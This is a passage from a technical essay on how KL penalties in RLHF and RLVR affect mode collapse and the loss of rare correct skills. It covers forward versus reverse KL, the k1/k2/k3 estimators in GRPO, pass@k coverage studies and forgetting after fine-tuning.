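| 0.01% | 0.00046 | 0.0099 |
| One in a million | 0.000009 | 0.0100 |

As a mode shrinks, the forward KL's pull to restore it grows and levels off at p, the mode's original share. The reverse KL's pull peaks when the mode has lost about 63% of that share, then fades towards zero because the factor q, the mode's current share, shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows. When the current share is one in a million, the forward pull is more than a thousand times stronger. With exact gradients, a step size of 1 and a beta of 1, raising the share from one in a million to one in 100,000 would take about 230 steps under the forward KL and 107,000 under the reverse.

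This is consistent with the tilted distribution. If the rare mode's reward is lower by d, the reward pushes its logit down with a force of q · (1 − q) · d, which contains the same shrinking factor as the reverse KL pull. The two forces balance at the share that the tilted distribution prescribes. But both are so weak for a nearly vanished mode that a real training run ends long before it reaches that share (the DAPO run above lasted 300 steps).

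Nearly all of the reverse KL's pull toward the rare mode comes from sampled responses that show it. When only one in a million of the policy's responses shows the mode, each such response gets a bonus of 9.2 · beta, but training rarely samples one. The forward KL instead averages over the reference model's responses. One in a hundred of those shows the rare mode, and training on them raises the mode's probability directly.

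The forward KL therefore needs samples from the reference model to deliver its stronger pull. In principle, training could instead use the policy's own samples and weight each by ref/pi. The one response in a million that shows the mode would then have a weight of 10,000, and the average pull would again be 0.01. But almost no batch would contain that response, and all the other responses would push the mode slightly down.

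### Which divergence does the code penalise?

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates the KL from sampled ones. With L = log(pi/ref) for a sampled response, the three common estimators are:

k1 = L

k2 = L²/2

k3 = ref/pi − 1 + L

The k1, k2 and k3 estimators come from an informal note by John Schulman. Over the policy's samples, k1 and k3 both average to the reverse KL. k3 is k1 plus the term ref/pi − 1, which averages to zero and generally makes the estimate less noisy. k2 is biased but accurate when the policy is close to the reference model.

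Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a KL estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each response and the probability of sampling that response, and the true gradient includes both effects. If a developer subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, training captures only the change in sampling probabilities. If the developer instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, training captures only the change in the estimates.

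For whole responses, minimising the penalty then follows the gradient of these quantities on average:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reverse KL | Nothing, only noise |
| k2 | Not a KL: it discourages responses whose probability has changed either way | Reverse KL |
| k3 | Reverse KL *minus* forward KL | Forward KL |

GRPO's loss includes k3 as an estimate of the reverse KL, but differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos, who use the two names the other way round, call this a bug rather than a design choice. The whole effect comes from the term ref/pi − 1, which was added only to reduce noise. Without that term, k3 becomes k1, which does not restrain the policy when used in the loss.

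#### Does GRPO get the forward KL's protection?

GRPO has no samples from the reference model, so it weights the policy's own samples by ref/pi. Because those samples almost never include a mode that has nearly vanished, GRPO rarely gets the forward KL's strong pull toward such a mode.

GRPO also applies the penalty token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the result resembles a forward KL on each next token, but at points in the text that the policy reaches. Suppose the rare solution to the combinatorics problem begins by defining a generating function. Once the policy stops writing that first line, it no longer reaches the later steps, and the penalty does nothing to preserve them. Computing the forward KL over the whole vocabulary at each token, instead of using only the sampled token, would restore the pull towards the unusual first line but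 still would not cover the steps after it.

Skills can decay in situations that the policy no longer visits, because training on other situations changes shared parameters. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this in games and simulated robotics. In one case, a robot arm that could already pick up and place objects had to learn to open a drawer first. It forgot how to handle the objects before it learned to open the drawer.

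One study compared two penalties, both based on the forward KL from the original policy. One used situations that the current policy visited, as GRPO does, and the other used a stored set from the original training. In the dungeon game NetHack, the penalty on visited situations worked best and helped double the previous best score for a neural network. In robot tasks and another game, Montezuma's Revenge, it failed completely, while the penalty on stored situations preserved the later skills. The penalty on visited situations failed partly because of a lack of coverage and partly because it held the policy to the original's behaviour in places where the original had never been trained.

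#### What the estimators did in practice

Putting k3 in the reward is much worse for rare modes. When a mode has fallen from 1% to one in a million, k1 gives its rare appearances a bonus of 9.2 · beta. For the same response, k3 is about 9,990, and the code subtracts beta times this amount from the reward, so it penalizes a response that the KL penalty should make more likely. k2 has the same fault, but its value is only about 42.

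Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every beta from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

Of these, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. For Qwen at a beta of 0.05, the relative improvement over k3 in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Average accuracy is a poor measure of rare skills, though. k3 in the loss also kept the forward KL lower and the policy's entropy higher, as one would expect if it retained more of the reference model's behaviour. The researchers did not test whether this preserved rare correct answers.

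When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a beta of 0.001, a correct reverse KL gradient and k3 in the loss reached similar rewards at similar divergences. The choice mattered when they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, whose distribution was much further from its own. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress.

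Their conclusion that the KL direction makes little practical difference when the policy stays close to the reference may hold for reward, but it does not follow for rare skills. Shrinking a mode's probability from 1% to one in a million adds only 0.01 nats to the reverse KL, so a policy can look very close to its reference even when the two directions pull on that mode with forces that differ a thousandfold.

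These details make the evidence from RLVR harder to interpret. ProRL, for example, used GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model. If it kept GRPO's usual estimator, it lost skills under a poorly sampled forward KL. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy also stops the penalty from protecting anything the policy has already lost.

### When the model cannot fit the target

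All of this assumes that the policy can represent the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what happens when it cannot. The analysis starts from the *filtered model*, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers and renormalised. On the problem with two correct methods, the filtered model uses the rare one 3.2% of the time. Of all policies that are always correct, it has the smallest reverse KL from the reference, −log c, which is 1.17 nats here. The tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as beta approaches zero.

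Without a KL penalty, the filtered model and a policy that always repeats one correct answer score the same, since both earn a reward of 1. With a small penalty, the filtered model scores slightly higher. At a beta of 0.001, dropping the rare method from the filtered model lowers the objective by only about 0.00003. Raising accuracy by one percentage point increases the objective by 0.01, as much as reducing the divergence by ten nats.

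The filtered model can also be hard to represent. To reproduce it, a policy has to multiply the reference probability of each next token by

(chance of a correct answer after this token) / (chance before it)

where both chances assume that the reference model writes the rest. The policy would have to judge every partial solution this accurately. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard autoregressive model can match the filtered model. Repeating a single correct answer, by contrast, requires only memorising one sequence of tokens. He therefore expects a low beta to drive a limited model towards a few correct answers.

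#### The toy experiment

His example has three possible tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and sequences of length three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possibilities. The reference model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy's third token can depend on the second but not on the first, so the policy cannot simply remember the first token and repeat it at the end. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly. Training from the reference model gave:

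| Beta | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained policy gives these six almost no probability at a beta of 0.2, and at 0.1 it gives almost none to 111 and 222 either. The same pattern appeared with eight randomly generated reference models.

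A policy with the same restriction could stay much closer to the filtered model. Dymetman found the policy that minimises the forward KL from the filtered model, and its divergence was about 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. But it was correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference, because a policy with this restriction can't keep all nine correct sequences without also producing many wrong ones.

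The restriction explains why the policy drops most correct sequences, but not why it keeps only one. Training failed to find a better policy that also satisfies the restriction. This policy copies each token from the one before, so it produces only 000, 111 and 222, which are all correct. If it gives them their relative frequencies under the reference model, its reverse KL is lower than that of a policy producing only 000, so its objective is higher at any beta above zero.

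Dymetman reports a related failure in a policy that lacked the restriction and could represent the filtered model exactly. When beta was small, the policy still collapsed under exact gradient ascent from the reference model, because the steep gain in accuracy early in training drove it towards a single answer before it could approach the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate beta greatly reduced the collapse.

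He suggests targeting the filtered model directly with another divergence, as the alpha-DPG method does. The reverse KL cannot be used for this because it is infinite for any policy that gives wrong answers some probability. The unrestricted experiment also suggests a simpler precaution, lowering beta in stages. A large language model is far more flexible than one that can see only the previous token, so the limits of the model family may matter less in practice than in the toy example, although flexibility alone did not prevent the collapse.

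## What has been measured, and are the skills gone or only rarely sampled?

Studies of RLHF have mostly measured variety, while studies of RLVR have mostly measured competence. A model can lose variety without losing competence. For example, a model that words every summary the same way may bore readers, but its summaries can all be good. If a model no longer finds the one method that solves a problem, it has lost a competence, even if its wrong answers are varied.

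### Variety after RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first on written examples and then with a reward model and a KL penalty (beta = 0.05). They drew 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 posts. They measured diversity by the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and how often one summary contradicted another.

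The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's when measured by word sequences or embeddings, but not meaningfully different when measured by contradictions. Across different posts, the gap was much smaller, but the RLHF model still tended to produce more similar text. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not reduce variety in word sequences or embeddings, so the reward model's scoring cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because best-of-16 diverges from the supervised model by only about 1.8 nats and the RLHF policy may have diverged further.

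The evidence for this finding is also narrow. Initial experiments on instruction following showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their metrics suit short outputs.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) distinguishes the spread of a model's next-token probabilities from the variety of its complete outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently, so a fall in token entropy does not reliably show how many different answers a model has stopped giving.

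### Which stage removes the variety?

Studies differ on which stage of post-training reduces output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite earlier papers that attribute the loss to the reward step in creative tasks, to DPO in storytelling and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. They then tracked diversity across the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with several versions. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct version was trained further from Think's supervised checkpoint, on data from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

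The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage, on average:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity in Think came before any preference training or reinforcement learning. DPO, which has the reverse KL in its objective, reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, and Instruct had more left at that point. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty and changed diversity little on average, although on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Instruct lost a further 37% of the base model's diversity.

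Think's stories became more similar in meaning even though their wording became more varied. On a story-writing task, its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A model acting as judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

#### Variety among correct answers

Some of the lost diversity was among incorrect outputs. Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among only the correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the drop in diversity that remained was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark, and less than 10% on another, HumanEval.

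Even a real narrowing among correct answers doesn't necessarily reduce competence. On GSM8K, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, although Think succeeded in 93% of single attempts and the base model in 56%. The narrowing does make extra samples less useful. Two models each answered about 49% of algebra problems correctly, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. A majority vote over 16 samples raised that model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

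Changes in style can also damage competence. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each answer in several wordings. If a teacher is always right but prefers some wordings, supervised training on its answers can introduce errors on a task that the classifier had mastered. Reward-based training with exact gradients introduces no errors if the classifier starts with no preference between wordings. A language model always starts with such preferences, so the proof identifies a possible mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice.

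### Coverage at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RLVR version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its RLVR version solved. In one block of about 50 programming problems, four were solved only before training and one only after.

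Those comparisons use finished models from different developers. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
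| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell by about 58 training problems and 43 held-out ones, net of any gains. The fall on the training problems is more informative because poor generalisation to new prompts cannot explain it. The checker rewarded correct answers to these problems during training, but the model still stopped finding correct answers to some of them.

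The crossing does not always occur. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three of the resulting models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the held-out problems. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six did. GRPO's advantage on MATH500 had disappeared by step 300, which suggests that the length of training matters as much as the choice of algorithm.

#### Questions lost after fine-tuning

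Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, counted the questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. Across 13 models, some trained by supervised learning and some by reinforcement learning, these made up an average of 9.5% of the questions on three benchmarks. For example, OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from its base model's 42.5%, but the questions that only the base model answered correctly made up 9.2% of the benchmark.

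They also trained three Qwen models and saved eight checkpoints from each run. On 6.4% to 56.1% of a benchmark's questions, at least one earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the last one did not.

These figures are weaker evidence about rare skills than they appear, because the researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. An answer can change when two nearly equally probable continuations swap rank, while a skill that appears in 1% of sampled responses would hardly ever appear in a greedy answer, before or after training.

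The largest figures also come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random eight times on each question would get 90% of the questions right at least once, and 65% of the questions would count as forgotten. The model with the 56.1% figure ended at 25.3% accuracy, which is chance level. The 15% to 19% of questions counted as forgotten on OlympiadBench are harder to attribute to guessing.

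### Could lucky guesses explain the crossing?

Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Most mathematics checkers test only the final answer, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would solve 64% of the problems. A base model makes more varied mistakes than a trained one, so it should hit more correct answers by accident, which could explain its lead at large k.

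Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check whether it supported their correct answers. On GSM8K, they looked at the problems each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, which is where rare skills would be. Each model had 25 such problems. At least one correct answer had valid reasoning on 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RLVR model's. On AIME 2024, they removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any working, and the pass@k curves still crossed. Among the hardest remaining problems, they found valid reasoning in five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the RLVR model's six.

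The samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model benefits more from luck. Programming provides better evidence, because the curves crossed there too and passing a full set of unit tests by accident is nearly impossible. Guessing probably inflates individual scores on AIME at very large k, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern well.

### Evidence that training can expand coverage

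Total coverage can fall even as a model starts to solve some new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. An appreciable fraction became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved.

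Newly solved problems alone do not prove that the model learned anything new. If a problem has a 0.2% success rate per attempt, an unchanged model has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256. But chance also moves problems from solved to unsolved, so an excess of newly unsolved problems over newly solved ones indicates a real loss.

Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems with more correct answers, pass@256 fell, and the drop grew with the number of correct answers. They explain this with the pass@k formula. A problem with a one-in-eight success rate will almost certainly be solved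 within 256 attempts, so further training on it cannot add coverage and can only concentrate the policy on fewer solutions.

Their version of the argument is too strong, because one success in eight attempts does not mean that the true success rate is one in eight. A problem with a 1% success rate has at least one success in 8% of groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%. At a 0.1% success rate, pass@256 is 23%. These rare successes are the most important to reinforce in training.

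*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different periods, because early training exploits answers that already work, which can narrow coverage, while prolonged training encourages exploration, which can expand it. The long runs described so far do not fit this account easily. Coverage was still falling at step 450 in Yue and colleagues' experiment, and ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) lost far more questions than it gained in Wu and colleagues' counts. Individual tasks may still follow the two-stage pattern.

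Training on another model's solutions expands coverage more reliably. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a much stronger model's reasoning, scored well above its base model at every k they tested. The stronger model's reasoning included methods that the base model would rarely or never have sampled.

### Why the loss is silent

A training run can improve on every number in its log while its coverage falls. Suppose half the problems in a test are ordinary ones, which the reference model solves 60% of the time. The other half yield only to a method that it uses 1% of the time. Early in training the policy also picks up a habit: it opens every answer with a phrase that the reference uses in half of its answers. Later it uses the phrase 80% of the time. If the phrase has no effect on correctness and everything else keeps its proportions, the numbers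 are:

| | Reference | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary problems | 60% | 90% | 92% |
| Success on hard problems | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average reward, or pass@1 | 30.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| pass@100 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 50.5% |

From the earlier checkpoint to the later one, the reward rises and the divergence falls by more than half. A developer choosing between them would choose the later one, even though it has almost lost the rare method. Losing that method adds only 0.005 nats to the average divergence, while weakening a harmless habit removes a hundred times as much.

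Reward and coverage follow the same pattern in real training runs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The training log showed steady progress over the same period, with the success rate on the training problems rising from 69% to 77%.

Checking outputs one at a time would not reveal the loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on failures of measurement in AI systems, points out that a collapsed policy's outputs are good by the measures applied to each one. The damage appears only in properties of the whole distribution, such as variety and task coverage, which standard training logs leave out. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short commentary, says that users can see the improvement in a typical answer at once but can see the lost variety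 only across a large collection of outputs.

### Does a stronger penalty preserve more?

Few of these studies vary the KL penalty while holding the rest of the training fixed:

| Study | Comparison | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, extra runs | RLHF at four penalty strengths | beta from 0.01 to 1.0 |
| Yue and colleagues, extra run | GRPO with and without a penalty | 0 or 0.001 |
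| Yue and colleagues, main training run | Base model and later checkpoints | None |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Successive stages of released models | None in the reinforcement learning stage |
| Chen and colleagues | Successive stages of a run | Not varied |
| Li and colleagues | Models before, during and after fine-tuning | Not varied |

The two results that isolate the effect of the KL penalty are both the opposite of what one would expect. Kirk and colleagues found that a higher beta gave less variety among summaries of the same post, and generally worse summaries. As beta grows, the exact optimum (the tilted distribution) approaches the supervised model, which was more varied than the RLHF model. The optimum therefore does not obviously explain the result, and the cause may be how the optimiser behaved under a heavy penalty.

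When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This was a small check at one penalty strength. Also, if the code used GRPO's usual estimator, the penalty's gradient was a poorly sampled estimate of the gradient of the forward KL rather than the reverse KL.

Neither experiment compares reverse KL with forward KL. But together with the losses in runs that had no penalty, they show that the KL penalty does not cause all of the narrowing and that a stronger penalty does not reliably prevent it.

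### Erased or improbable?

A language model gives every response some probability, so no skill disappears in the strict sense. In practice, if a different prompt or sampling setting brings a skill back, it was still in the weights and the model had only stopped sampling it. A skill the model has to relearn from examples is better described as erased.

#### Changing the temperature

The simplest test is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. Yue and colleagues raised it for an RLVR model, from 0.6 to 0.9 on one benchmark, until its outputs had about the same entropy as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so training had done more than sharpen all the probabilities evenly.

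The failure does not show that the skills were gone. Sampling at temperature T raises a token's odds to the power 1/T. If a method depends on one opening choice whose probability training has cut to one in a million, a temperature of 0.9 lowers it further, to about one in five million. A temperature high enough to bring that choice back would fill the rest of the solution with errors.

#### Changing the prompt

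Prompting can reach a suppressed skill more selectively. *Verbalized Sampling*, which also provides the evidence on typicality bias, asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. These answers vary more than repeated replies to an ordinary prompt. Since the weights are the same, the model must have kept the ability to produce that variety. But most of this evidence comes from tasks such as creative writing, and a model that can still write an unusual story may have lost the ability to write an unusual proof. When writing a list, the model can also see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each answer is sampled independently.

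Karouzos and colleagues tried another change of prompt, which had no such effect. They made the Think version of Olmo 3 answer without its usual reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block before each answer. Diversity remained about as low as before on nearly every task, while accuracy fell by 18% to 32% on most of the mathematics and programming tasks. They conclude that the collapse is in the weights. The test supports only the narrower claim that the reasoning format does not cause the collapse, because another prompt might still bring out skills that this one did not.

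Showing a model a solution written by someone else can test whether a skill remains without a search for the right prompt. Wu and colleagues did this with AIME questions that ProRL could no longer solve, and measured the perplexity of the solutions. Their figures correspond to a geometric mean probability per token of 47% under ProRL and 59% under its starting model. ProRL still assigned these solutions fairly high probability, which suggests that much of the competence remained. However, the test supplies every earlier step, and a model may be able to continue a solution that it would never begin.

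#### Returning to earlier weights

Li and colleagues spread their samples over several checkpoints instead of drawing them all from the last one. Dividing 64 samples among eight checkpoints of a GRPO run raised coverage by more than 19 points on AIME 2024, 13 on a set of easier competition problems, and 4 on AIME 2025. The AIME gains amount to about six problems in 2024 and one in 2025.

This is useful to a developer who has kept the checkpoints, and it confirms that the model had abilities during training that the final version rarely shows. It cannot establish whether those abilities survive in the final weights, because the recovered answers come from earlier checkpoints. Some of the gain may also come from pooling answers from eight slightly different models.

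Averaging the final weights with those of an earlier model has a similar limitation. If the averaged model regains a lost skill, the earlier weights may have restored it. The result would still show that the old and new abilities can coexist in one network, which matters for a remedy. But only a test that leaves the final model's weights unchanged can show that the model had retained the skill.

#### Training further

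Further training can restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that Instruct's supervised stage, which started from the already collapsed Think checkpoint, recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured how often two samples from a model match and how often two samples from the population it should imitate match. In all four models tested, fine-tuning on more data from that population brought the two rates closer together. In both cases, the model may have learned the missing variety from the new data.

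Reinforcement learning gives a cleaner test because it rewards answers the model generates itself, without supplying any. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on written mathematical reasoning and tracked its average score on six benchmarks outside the training task. The score peaked early at 55.3% and then fell to 51.1%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised it to 54.6%, although this training did not include those benchmarks. The model is unlikely to have relearned the lost ability from scratch, so much of it had probably stayed in the weights.

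In a card game that the researchers studied in more detail, reinforcement learning restored performance only when it started from a middle range of supervised checkpoints, where the model succeeded in roughly 40% to 80% of attempts. Outside that range, nearly all the rewards were alike, so the optimiser had little to learn from. A skill that appears once in a million samples on a given problem is far below that range.

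The recovered scores were also for single attempts. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k fell rapidly during supervised fine-tuning while pass@1 rose. Subsequent reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

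## Is the direction of the KL really the cause?

According to the standard explanation, RLHF loses skills because it minimises a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, so the policy keeps a few modes and drops the rest. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies this explanation to all the common RLVR algorithms. It even applies it to FlowRL, which specifies in advance the distribution the policy should match, because FlowRL also measures the mismatch with a reverse KL.

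Supporters of the explanation blame different divergences. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) blames the penalty, KL(pi||ref), and proposes replacing it with the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame KL(pi||pi\*), where pi\* is the tilted distribution. This divergence does not appear in the training code, but maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising it. They consider pi\* a good target because it keeps every correct answer, and argue that the policy loses modes while being trained towards it.

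In *The Choice of Divergence*, pass@k fell with a reverse-KL penalty, but it also fell with no KL term. This counts against blaming the penalty, which may fail to prevent a loss that happens without it but can't cause that loss.

### A flexible policy can match every peak

GX-Chen and colleagues challenge the explanation more generally. A policy that can take any shape ends up matching its target under either KL, as their version of the two-peak example illustrates, so the direction doesn't affect which modes the policy keeps. The rewards, the reference probabilities and beta determine which modes are in the target, and therefore which ones the policy keeps.

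Their toy problem with two good answers shows how much beta matters. The reference log probability is −4.05 for the familiar answer (reward 0.75) and −5.95 for the better one (reward 1.0), so the reference model gives the familiar answer e^1.9, or 6.7, times as often. In the tilted distribution, the better answer's probability relative to the familiar one is

exp(0.25/beta − 1.9)

The two are equally likely when beta = 0.25/1.9 = 0.132.

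| Beta | Better answer relative to familiar answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion |

Every row of the table uses a reverse KL penalty, yet the optimal policy puts little probability on the better answer at the top and almost none on the familiar answer at the bottom. The two probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only when beta is between about 0.10 and 0.21.

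### What a forward-KL penalty does

Suppose a developer replaces the penalty with beta · KL(ref||pi). It would be natural to expect training to become mass-covering, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the new objective is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL from any fixed target. The proof compares how much each objective gains when a little probability moves to a response y. Leaving out constants that are the same for every response, the gains are:

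Reward with reverse-KL penalty: r(y) − beta · log[pi(y)/ref(y)]

Reward with forward-KL penalty: r(y) + beta · ref(y)/pi(y)

Forward KL from a fixed target h: h(y)/pi(y)

The gain under the reverse-KL penalty equals −beta · log[pi(y)/pi\*(y)] plus a constant, which is what minimising beta · KL(pi||pi\*) would give. For the forward-KL penalty to match a forward KL in the same way, the target would have to be proportional to

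[r(y) + constant] · pi(y) + beta · ref(y)

This expression contains pi, so the supposed target changes whenever the policy does. The only exception is when every response gets the same reward, and then there is nothing to learn.

The policy appears in the expression because the expected reward is still an average over the policy's own samples. A forward-KL penalty holds the policy more firmly to the reference model's behavior, but the reward gives almost no push to a correct method that has nearly vanished from the policy. On the combinatorics problem, the reference model uses the rare correct method 1% of the time, and the tilted distribution at a beta of 0.1 uses it 3.2% of the time. A true forward KL from the tilted distribution, multiplied by the same beta, would pull a vanished method back with a force of 0.0032. The forward-KL penalty pulls with a force of only 0.001 because its target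 is the original 1%.

Optimizing the true forward KL requires training on samples from the tilted distribution, which are hard to obtain. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that some methods approximate this by fine-tuning only on a model's high-reward answers.

The same expressions show that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty is reached when r(y) + beta · ref(y)/pi(y) is equal for all responses. Two responses with the same reward therefore have the same ratio of probabilities as in the reference model, as they do under the reverse-KL penalty. On the combinatorics problem with a beta of 0.1, the rare method's probability at the optimum is 3.0% under the forward penalty and 3.2% under the reverse. The penalties differ more on wrong answers, which keep a probability of 6.7% under the forward penalty and 0.01% under the reverse.

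#### Where this critique stops

The argument describes where training ends if it runs to completion. One of the critics' own experiments shows that this endpoint does not fully explain what happens in training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for both. Since the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between the two numbers at any beta. With an ordinary KL penalty, however, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Unless the base model almost never answered 2, this collapse does not match the optimum. A more likely cause is the drift towards common answers under gradient ascent, which happens even when rewards are equal.

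The claim also became more cautious between versions. In the 2025 preprint, GX-Chen and colleagues argued that mode coverage depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they write that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. This is easier to defend, because changing the penalty does change training. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper's explanation is that the forward KL probably kept entropy higher than was useful, but the extra entropy might be useful to a developer trying to preserve rare methods.

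### Reinforcement learning often forgets less

Research on forgetting also casts doubt on the direction of the KL as the cause, because experiments have mostly found that supervised fine-tuning preserves less than reinforcement learning does. If the direction decided what a model keeps, supervised fine-tuning should preserve more, since it minimises a forward KL, KL(data||pi). Lambert shows that the usual training loss differs from this divergence only by the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change.

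In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared GRPO with no KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. For mathematics, the supervised answers came from DeepSeek R1. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in those scores.

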